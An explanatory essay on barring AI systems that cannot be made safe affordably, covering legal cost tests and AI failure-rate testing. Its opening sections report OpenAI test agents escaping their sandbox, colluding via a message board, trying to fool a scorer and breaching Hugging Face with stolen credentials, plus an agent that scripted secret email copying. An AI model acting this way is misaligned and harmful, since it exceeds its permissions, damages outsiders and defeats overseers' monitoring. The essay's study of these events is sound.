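# When regulators should bar or phase out AI systems that cannot be made safe at a cost their owners can meet

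## What does it mean that an AI system's safety costs cannot be met?

Governments sometimes forbid a product or activity because nobody can make it safe enough, or at least not at a price worth paying. An AI system's safety cost is the money, time and capability its owner (the company that develops or runs it) must give up to bring the system's risk down to a required level, plus the cost of whatever harm still happens. When an owner cannot meet that cost, a regulator may consider barring the system, which means forbidding the owner to build, release or use it. Whether to bar AI systems on these grounds was a theoretical question until 2026, when a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, brought it before courts and parliaments.

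### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents, programs that take many actions in a row without a person directing each one. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI left out some of the safeguards used in its commercial products so that it could measure the models' full ability.

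Many of the tasks may have had no solution. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed came from those 198. Stuck agents exploited an internal service that supplied them with software packages, using it to leave messages for each other and, from 8 July, to reach the internet. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset. According to OpenAI's technical report, over the next three days agents combined stolen credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software, ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

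The best outside evidence on the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it on impossible tasks. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer, but it did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores. METR acknowledged that it had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which it called often unreliable, that OpenAI could redact non-public information, and that checking OpenAI's own report was outside its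 remit.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, the company found that someone or something had taken over the package service. It closed the holes it knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later dated the hijacking of two user accounts and some probing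 of Hugging Face's servers to as early as 13 May, though he and others who looked at the evidence saw no sign that the probing had led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI, the owner of the agents, did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after it had ended, and said so publicly the next day.

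Observers disagree about what kind of failure the breach was. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The breach looks like a case of it. But Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought the word "rogue" misleading. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked and had cheated to do it. The difference affects the cost of a fix, because broken test questions are much cheaper to repair than a model's dispositions. METR's transcripts give each reading some support. Impossible tasks prompted the agents' behaviour, but many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside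 their task and joined in anyway, while a few refused.

OpenAI's account of the breach suggests that the company could have met the safety costs. It already had software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but it had not switched that software on for these tests. It estimated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the software with hindsight during its investigation, and no outsider has confirmed it. OpenAI also reported that its remedies brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", including pauses in training. An owner with less money, or with a more capable model, might not have a remedy it could afford. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), even Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia,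 who opposes new AI rules, said in September that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down, though he did not specify what would count as "unable".

### Who bears the harm

OpenAI bore part of the damage itself. The agents caused the outage of 4 July and on 19 July gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters, which OpenAI then had to rebuild. The company found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face had no say in the test and got nothing from it, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. OpenAI confirmed in its updates that the agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, as The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports.

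Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. An owner has reason to avoid harming itself, and some reason to avoid harming customers, who can leave or sue under their contracts. It has much less reason to spend money protecting strangers unless a law or a court makes it pay for their losses. The agents' task had the same problem on a small scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists, as one of the conditions for such hacking, that the agents' actions are judged without counting harm to others.

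Whether OpenAI would have to bear the outsiders' costs was still in dispute months later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked the company for the complete records of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's community to build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public-interest law group sued in California on 29 September and accused OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions. The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access, which is closer to a narrow bar than to damages. OpenAI called the suit "without merit", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents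 hacking again*.

### Four situations

An owner who tells a regulator that it cannot meet a system's safety cost may mean any of four things.

It may mean that no known measure reduces the risk enough at any price. Every system has some residual risk, which remains after the owner has taken all its safety measures. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its commercial product could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A hundredth of 700 attacking agents is still seven, and the real number could be much higher or lower because these agents recruited one another. If the required level is "no escapes, ever", perhaps no capable agent can reach it, so whether a system is impossible to make safe depends on the level of safety required.

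Models with open weights are the clearest example. Weights are the numerical parameters that make up a model, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone copy and run the model. Suppose the developer learns a month later that the model is good at breaking into hospitals' computers. The developer can correct its own copy but cannot correct or retrieve the copies on other people's machines, whatever it spends. Subsidies, loans or a richer owner would not help. The regulator must decide before the weights are published whether to accept the risk or forbid publication.

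Forbidding publication can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face's response to the breach illustrates. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time (several laws define them by the computing power used to train them). The companies hosting those models had set them to refuse requests involving attack code, using safeguards that could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

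Whether a fault has a known repair can also change over time. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, but never ran them. The company suspected, but was not certain, that training meant to protect its models from malicious instructions had caused the behaviour. An owner cannot buy a dependable repair for a fault until it knows the cause. Research may find the cause later, which is a reason for regulators to write a bar so that it can be lifted.

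An owner may instead mean that a safety measure exists but costs more than that owner can pay. A start-up of ten people, for example, might want to test a swarm of hacking agents. METR's inquiry alone used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free, and OpenAI drew on teams from across the company and on outside security specialists. The start-up could afford none of this. The same system might be acceptable under another owner, so a regulator could turn down the start-up without rejecting the technology. It could also allow more time, or the state could pay for a testing centre that small firms share. Rules that only rich companies can satisfy shut out their rivals. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, warned of "moat digging" when large AI companies lobbied for regulation while asking for exemptions from competition law. But an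 agent that destroys a stranger's records does the same harm whether its owner is large or small.

Often the owner could pay for a safety measure, but the measure costs more than the system is worth to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a retailer's AI purchasing agent logs into its suppliers' computers. The agent saves the retailer $2 million a year, but without constant monitoring it does $5 million of damage a year to the suppliers, so the retailer and its suppliers together lose $3 million. Monitoring that prevented all the damage would cost $3 million a year, which would still leave a loss of $1 million. Switching the agent off would avoid any loss. A regulator could get this result by requiring the monitoring, without a ban, because a retailer that wanted to avoid losing money would switch the agent off.

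If the damage were $500,000 a year instead, the agent would produce a net gain of $1.5 million without monitoring, and a rule requiring monitoring would end a system that does more good than harm. But the retailer would receive the gain while the suppliers suffered the damage, and these figures don't show whether that is acceptable if the retailer doesn't compensate them. The figures also leave out any benefit to the public. If the agent worked in a hospital and shortened waiting lists, its value to patients might far exceed its value to the owner, and the state might reasonably pay for the monitoring.

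Finally, an owner may pay for every measure the law requires and still be unable to pay for the harm its system might cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down when he made this forecast, and nobody has measured its probability. Much smaller losses can create the same problem. A company of OpenAI's size could survive a $100 million claim, but the ten-person start-up would go bankrupt and leave its victims with most of the loss. Lawyers call such an owner judgment-proof. It can lose no more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it only weakly. A regulator might therefore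 require insurance or a deposit in advance, or limit how many agents the owner may run. A bar becomes a serious option if no insurer will take the risk.

A system can fit more than one of these descriptions. The owner usually knows best which apply, but also has a motive to describe an unprofitable measure as impossible.

### The forms a bar can take

People in public debate often use "ban" to mean any order that stops an AI system, but these orders differ in whom they bind and how they end.

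- A ban forbids a kind of system or use to everyone, normally with no end date and no procedure for applying.
- A refused licence stops one applicant where the law requires permission in advance. The applicant can return with a safer system or better evidence, and the refusal does not bind its competitors.
- A suspension is temporary and ends when the owner, or sometimes the government, has met stated conditions.
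- A recall reaches systems that people already use. The owner must withdraw them, or repair them before anyone uses them again.
- A phase-out is a bar that takes effect by stages on a published timetable, usually with exemptions, so that users have time to find a substitute.

A single proposal may combine several kinds of restriction. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 3 September would permanently ban superintelligent AI and suspend other advanced AI development until a new agency has rules in place, MeriTalk reported. The same month, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for outright bans on some uses of AI and for prior approval of high-risk systems, which would work as a licence.

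Recalls are harder for software than for cars, even when the owner cooperates and has never released the model. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the breach and locked away their weights. Six days later it shut down one more version that its staff had since found still running. When a model's weights are open, nobody controls all the copies, so a regulator can't order any one owner to recall them all.

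The wording also has to specify which activities the bar covers. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A bar on selling or publishing dangerous models would not have applied to it, so a rule would have had to cover building, training or internal testing.

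## How do regulators decide that safety costs too much, or that cost does not matter?

Legal systems differ on what regulators should compare the cost of a safety measure with when an owner says it is too high. Under a cost-benefit test, a regulator requires a measure, or allows an activity, only if the total benefits exceed the total costs. Under a feasibility test, it requires the safest practice that an industry as a whole can achieve and survive. British regulators require a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to (far greater than) the risk it removes. US nuclear law sets a safety floor that every plant must reach whatever the cost. An owner's lack of money alone is not an excuse under any of these tests, although regulators applying the feasibility test do consider what the whole industry can afford.

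The tests give different results in this invented example. Suppose an AI system produces $4 billion a year in benefits, of which $1 billion is profit for its owner and the rest goes to users and the wider public. Each year it has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, which averages $5 billion a year. A safety measure costing $3 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.1% and the average harm to $500 million a year.

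Society loses $1 billion a year (4 minus 5) if the system runs without the measure, and gains $500 million (4 minus 3 minus 0.5) if it runs with it. Switching the system off brings neither gain nor loss, so it is worth running only with the measure. But the owner earns $1 billion and would have to spend $3 billion on the measure, which it cannot do for long.

### Total costs against total benefits

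The best-known formula for the cost-benefit test comes from a dispute over a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a pier in New York Harbor with five other barges after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines. It hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

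Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the injury if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula and used the algebra only to make the idea clearer. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours and must bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

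Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test Hand used differs somewhat from the one economists now use under his name. Economists usually compare the cost of each extra precaution with how much it reduces average harm. In the invented example, the measure costs $3 billion and reduces average harm from $5 billion to $500 million, a reduction of $4.5 billion, so an owner that ran the system without the measure would be negligent.

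Courts apply Hand's formula after an accident to decide who pays. A regulator deciding whether a system may run at all must also compare running it in the best available way with not having it. Suppose the only available safety measure cost $6 billion a year instead of $3 billion. The owner could leave it out without being negligent, because it would cost more than the harm it prevented. Yet the unprotected system would still leave society $1 billion a year worse off than it would be without the system. US chemicals law long applied a similar balancing test, called "unreasonable risk".

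Neither comparison considers whether the owner can afford the measure. Since users and the public gain $3 billion a year from the system, the owner might raise its prices to pay for the measure, or the state might cover the $2 billion shortfall. If neither happens, the cost-benefit test supports barring the system, because running it without the measure is worse for society than switching it off.

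Critics object that the test needs numbers that nobody has. An easy mistake in those numbers can completely change the result. The table varies only the yearly chance of the harm in the example, and assumes that the measure always cuts this chance to a tenth of what it was.

| Yearly chance of the harm without the measure | Society's yearly result without the measure | Society's yearly result with the measure | Best choice |
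|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | gain of $1.5bn | gain of $0.75bn | Run it without the measure |
| 1% | loss of $1bn | gain of $0.5bn | Run it with the measure |
| 3% | loss of $11bn | loss of $0.5bn | Switch it off |

Defenders of the test can answer that a regulator rarely needs the exact figure. Here it needs to know only whether the chance is below about 0.67%, where the measure costs more than it saves, or above 2%, where the system is not worth running even with the measure. A regulator that refuses to write down any figure still has to rely on a guess to decide, and an unpublished guess is harder to challenge than a published one.

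That answer works when the uncertainty is small compared with the distance between the thresholds, which in this example are a factor of three apart. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, even for industrial plants. HSE adds that if an owner has not used the most cautious values, a result that clears the limit by less than that factor is not a compelling case against a measure. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are probably even less certain, and the more uncertain they are, the less a cost-benefit test can settle.

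### What an industry can survive

The US Congress chose a different comparison for poisons in the workplace. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, must set the standard that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". Industries and unions disputed the meaning of those words, and three court decisions in 1980 and 1981 established most of the present test.

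The benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), established when the test begins to apply. OSHA had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit because the agency had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk at the old one. The court explained that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe, a passage later quoted in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Mikva, 1987). The lead opinion gave two rough markers. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant.

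Judges have not always required much proof that a risk is significant. Environmental Law Reporter (1982) summarises a challenge to federal rules on uranium mill waste, in which the objectors relied on the benzene case. The court thought that Congress itself had probably judged the risk significant, and in any case accepted the regulator's implicit finding.

In the cotton dust case, *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), textile companies argued that OSHA must also show that a standard's benefits justified its costs. The Supreme Court disagreed. It read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health ahead of everything except the limits of what industry could achieve. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it can therefore set a standard that would fail a cost-benefit test.

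In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a case about OSHA's lead standard, a federal appeals court held that a standard is feasible if the industry as a whole would survive, even if companies that could not afford to comply would close. OSHA must estimate the cost of compliance and show that it is unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. The court applied this test industry by industry, upholding the lead standard for several and sending it back to the agency for others whose ability to comply OSHA had not shown.

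In the invented example, the answer depends on what the owner's rivals can pay. Suppose four rivals run similar systems and each earns $5 billion a year. They could all spend $3 billion on the measure and stay in business, so a regulator could require it, and the owner, with only $1 billion of profit, would have to leave the market. If each rival also earned only $1 billion, the requirement would close the whole industry, so the regulator could not impose it under this test.

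The regulator would have to settle for a measure the industry could afford, and the result could be worse than a ban. If the best affordable measure cost $500 million a year and cut the chance of the harm from 1% to 0.8%, each system would still do $4 billion of harm in an average year. That would cancel out its entire benefit, so society would lose the $500 million spent on safety even though the industry had complied fully.

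The outcome can also depend on how the regulator defines the industry. If the regulator treats one kind of AI system as an industry and only one company makes it, closing that company closes the industry, so the company can use its own lack of money as a defence. It would not have that defence if the regulator counted it as one of many software firms. The definition matters more for frontier AI, which a handful of companies develop, than it did for cotton mills.

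Critics usually object that the feasibility test rewards industries that never invested in safety. An industry that has always left strangers or workers to bear the harm can set low prices and earn thin margins, then truthfully show that a serious safety measure would ruin it. A more careful industry has already built safety into its prices and research, so it will find the next measure easier to achieve and will have to adopt it.

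The courts have partly answered this complaint. In *Steelworkers*, the court let OSHA force technology by setting standards that companies could not yet meet but could probably learn to meet. The lead rule gave the slowest industries up to ten years. A distant deadline gives an industry that has neglected safety time to raise prices and pay for research. A single firm that lags behind gets no protection, because its competitors show what is feasible. But the complaint still holds if every firm in an industry has neglected safety and no technical remedy is in prospect. The other tests are stricter on this point. Hand had ruled in an earlier case about tugs without radios, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), that a whole trade may be careless, and HSE tells its inspectors that a practice is not necessarily good enough just because the whole industry follows it.

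### Gross disproportion

British law presumes that an owner will adopt a safety measure unless the owner can show why it should not. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard specialists often call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal gave the words their meaning in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), when it considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk should be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave a measure out only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, the risk being "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

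HSE's checklist turns this into arithmetic. An owner divides the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it would prevent. If the result is greater than a number called the disproportion factor, the owner may leave the measure out:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

An ordinary cost-benefit test is the same calculation with a factor of one. HSE has no fixed formula for how far above one the factor should go, and the courts have given it no authoritative guidance, so the choice is a matter of judgement. Its nuclear specialists start from figures that HSE submitted to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in the 1980s: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The factor rises with the risk because Lord Justice Tucker, also in *Edwards*, said that cost should weigh less as the risk grows.

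In a worked example from the checklist, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening each year. HSE values each death prevented at about £1.34 million, in 2003 prices, and gives lower values to injuries. Eliminating the risk over the plant's 25-year life is therefore worth £9,283. If a factor of 10 is applied to that benefit, the owner might have to spend up to about £93,000. The sum is small relative to the 360 people at risk because the explosion has only a 1-in-4,000 chance of happening in the plant's lifetime.

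HSE instructs its inspectors to ignore a company's size and finances, and whether a particular project would remain viable, so that competitors face the same rules. Inspectors do consider a plant's age, because adding a safety device to an old plant usually costs more than designing it into a new one. An old plant may therefore lawfully run at a higher risk. The owner of an AI system already in use could make the same argument about a safeguard that requires retraining the model.

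In the invented example, the measure costs $3 billion and prevents $4.5 billion of harm, a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 0.67. The owner would have to adopt it under any factor of one or more. With a factor of 10, the owner would have to adopt even a measure costing $45 billion a year. Because the owner cannot pay, it must stop running the system, even though no official has banned it.

The result is also less sensitive to errors than the result of a cost-benefit test. If the true chance of the harm were 0.5%, the measure would prevent only $2.25 billion of harm and would fail a cost-benefit test. But its cost would be about 1.3 times the harm prevented, so a regulator using even the lowest Sizewell factor for the public, 2, would still require it. HSE acknowledges that the factor partly makes up for imprecise estimates by erring on the side of safety. If the 0.5% estimate is right, however,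 society gains $750 million a year less than if the system ran without the measure, and if the owner closes the system instead, society forgoes $1.5 billion a year.

HSE supplements the ratio with three bands of risk, set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year for an ordinary worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable except in unusual circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and regulators will not usually press for further reductions. Between these levels, owners apply the gross disproportion test. The document also suggests that society should tolerate at most a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

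An owner cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify a risk in the unacceptable band. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular on major chemical hazards, told owners to reduce such risks "almost irrespective of cost". If the disaster in the invented example would kill at least 50 people, the system's risk would be five times the 1-in-5,000 limit even with the $3 billion measure. British practice therefore includes something like a safety floor. But the limits are HSE policy rather than law, unlike the duty to do what is reasonably practicable, and the circular noted that HSE did not then enforce reductions in risks that were high only because many people might die together.

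The nuclear industry and its advisers have attacked the test. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, commissioned by the prime minister, John Fingleton (2025) argued that regulators and companies in the industry spend heavily on tiny risks. He traced part of the problem to the figure of 1 in a million. The nuclear regulator divided it by 5%, the standard assumption for how much each sievert of radiation adds to a person's risk of a fatal cancer. This gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a plant, less than a hundredth of what an average person in Britain receives anyway. He described one reactor design to which the developer added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

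Fingleton also doubted the legal basis of the test. In *Baker v. Quantum Clothing* (2011), the Supreme Court judge Lord Mance called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, though lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. Fingleton recommended replacing the test with one of plain proportionality, under which regulators would also consider whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. At present they count only the owner's costs, so they would ignore the $3 billion a year that users and the public would lose if the invented system closed. Writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, Nail (2025) acknowledged in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the firm had proposed substantively the same replacement to the review.

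Fingleton's examples are better evidence against over-caution about small risks than against the test as a whole. The filters and the radiation target concern doses far below the legal limits, where the disproportion factor is supposed to fall to about one, so they do not show that a factor of 10 is too high for a possible disaster. His review also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and did not cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly to protect the people who supplied it. A defender of the test can add that the people at risk are usually not the people who profit, which is a reason to ask owners to spend more on a precaution than its expected benefit is worth.

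In March, the government promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to keep the phrase "grossly disproportionate" rather than adopt Fingleton's wording. It said it would consult by the summer and define the phrase in law for the nuclear industry before the end of the year. Britain still has no statutory definition of its central safety test after more than 75 years. A separate panel was to define acceptable and unacceptable risk for the industry by June. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported an analysis by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, which found that some of the work on risk definitions was more than 90 days late by late September.

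### A floor that cost cannot lower

The Atomic Energy Act requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure that nuclear plants give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Under a rule it issued in 1985, the commission would generally order backfits, which are safety improvements to licensed plants, only if they substantially increased protection and justified their cost. The rule exempted changes that a plant needed to reach adequate protection. But the commission told a court that it would still weigh costs whenever it redefined adequate protection.

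The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1987. Writing for the court, Mikva read the act as having two tiers. The commission must define and enforce adequate protection without considering cost. It may also order improvements beyond that level, and may consider cost when it does, even by strict cost-benefit analysis. The commission revised its rule in 1988 to follow this reading, and the court upheld the new version, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) records.

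Under Mikva's opinion, the commission must apply the standard "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty" from owners. It also may not consider what an owner has already spent. In a 1961 case about a reactor near Detroit, trade unions feared that the government would find it hard to refuse a licence once the company had spent heavily on construction. The Supreme Court answered that the company was building at its own risk and might never receive permission to operate. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer applying to release a model would get no credit for having spent billions on training it.

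Mikva's language makes the law's exclusion of cost sound slightly more certain than it is. He admitted that the 1961 decision was narrower than his own, and he relied largely on Congress never having mentioned cost in the provision, although it had written cost-benefit analysis into another statute as early as 1936. A second judge, Stephen Williams, agreed with the result but declined to join the discussion of adequate protection, because the two sides did not dispute what that provision meant. The NRC has nevertheless accepted the scheme. Its guidelines exclude cost from decisions on backfits needed for adequate protection or for compliance with existing requirements, and require a cost justification for all other backfits.

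Suppose the floor for the hypothetical AI system is a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of the $500 billion harm. The measure reduces the chance only to 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the floor. The regulator must bar the system even if a rich buyer or the state offers to pay the $3 billion. Society would give up the $500 million a year it would have gained by running the system with the measure.

A second measure might save the system. Suppose it costs another $600 million a year and brings the chance down to the floor. It would fail a cost-benefit test because it would prevent only $450 million of harm in an average year. A regulator applying the floor would still require it, and society would still gain $350 million a year from the system. An owner that could not afford both measures would have to close.

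The main objection to floors is that they leave out forgone benefits, such as the lost $500 million. Those benefits may include safety. If the system helped hospitals diagnose patients, some people might die because the regulator had barred it, and a floor based only on deaths caused by the system would leave them out. The same problem arises when a country refuses a nuclear plant and burns coal instead.

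In a well-known answer from 1973, which Mikva quoted with approval, the NRC's predecessor said that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". That is a good reason for engineers to ignore need when they judge how dangerous a plant is, especially since its owner has a strong incentive to exaggerate its product's benefits. But the objectors can accept that point and still ask why society should refuse a risk that is worth taking.

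A better reply is that averages are a poor guide to disasters. With an average loss of $500 million a year, which sounds bearable, society would lose nothing in most years and $500 billion in a rare one. No owner could compensate the victims, who would probably include people who had never used the system. A legislature may reasonably give up some average gain to avoid that. The reply is much weaker for harms that are small, frequent and easy to compensate, so it supports a safety floor for catastrophic risks, but not for every fault in an AI system.

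It also leaves open where the number should come from. Mikva held that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, but the act gives no figure, so the commission has to choose a level above zero without asking what a lower one would cost. It is hard to see how anyone could do this without some idea of what is practical. Fingleton argues instead that the elected government should define the tolerable level of risk, because doing so means judging how society values an activity's benefits as well as its dangers. Regulators would then apply that definition. The government would consider benefits when it set the level, and owners could not raise them again in each case. The level chosen would decide whether the invented system with its $3 billion measure is allowed, since a floor of 1 in 1,000 would admit it and a floor of 1 in 10,000 would bar it.

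## Can the risk of an AI system and the cost of making it safe be measured?

To weigh an AI system's risk against the cost of making it safe, a regulator needs a figure for each. Engineers can estimate fairly well how often a narrow system, such as a car's pedestrian detector, will fail, but nobody has a reliable way to do this for a general-purpose model. Much of the information about the cost of making such a model safe comes from the companies that sell it.

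### Failure rates that a regulator can check

Aviation authorities express acceptable risk as a number. A critical aircraft function, such as flight control, may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems in a similar way. A public authority would first choose the highest failure rate it will accept and the conditions in which that rate must hold. For a car's automatic braking system, the conditions might include glare, a scratched lens and an ageing sensor. A tester would then run the system on a large sample of inputs from those conditions and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, a figure that the true rate is very unlikely to exceed. The system would pass if the bound were no higher than the authority's limit.

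Choosing how much risk to allow is a value judgement. Levy and Perl compare it to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. They found no numerical limit on risk in the main AI rules of the European Union, China or the United States. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to document their safety work but does not specify what failure rate the documents must demonstrate.

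Under this proposal, the tester can estimate how often a system will fail without waiting for it to fail. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the system's confidence in its highest-rated wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can use the curve to calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. When researchers compared such estimates with exact calculations for small aviation networks of about 300 neurons, the two differed by less than 1%.

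That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 10%, but the aviation limit is ten million times smaller than 1%. Levy and Perl calculate the margin for sampling error with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. To reduce that margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence, a tester would need ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) images, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer testing a million images a second would take more than 70,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. They offer their braking example as a proof of concept and did not test a real car.

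### The rule of three

A tester can manage with far fewer trials if they are independent of each other and the system never fails in any of them. Suppose the system fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a run this clean would happen less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

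p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure, and for the aviation limit about three billion. If the system fails once during the testing, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials instead of three million.

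Public tests of AI models are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight collections of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score puts the rate of harmful answers below about 1 in 700. Seven of the eight are large enough to establish a rate below 1 in 100, but none is large enough to establish a rate below 1 in 1,000. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. If people sent that model a million such prompts a day, it would give about 1,000 harmful answers daily.

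### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

The rule of three predicts how a system will behave only if the trials resemble its later use. Engineers can list most of the conditions that a car's camera will meet, but people ask general-purpose models to do almost anything, in any wording. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes of format made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5–20%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, and the company paused access.

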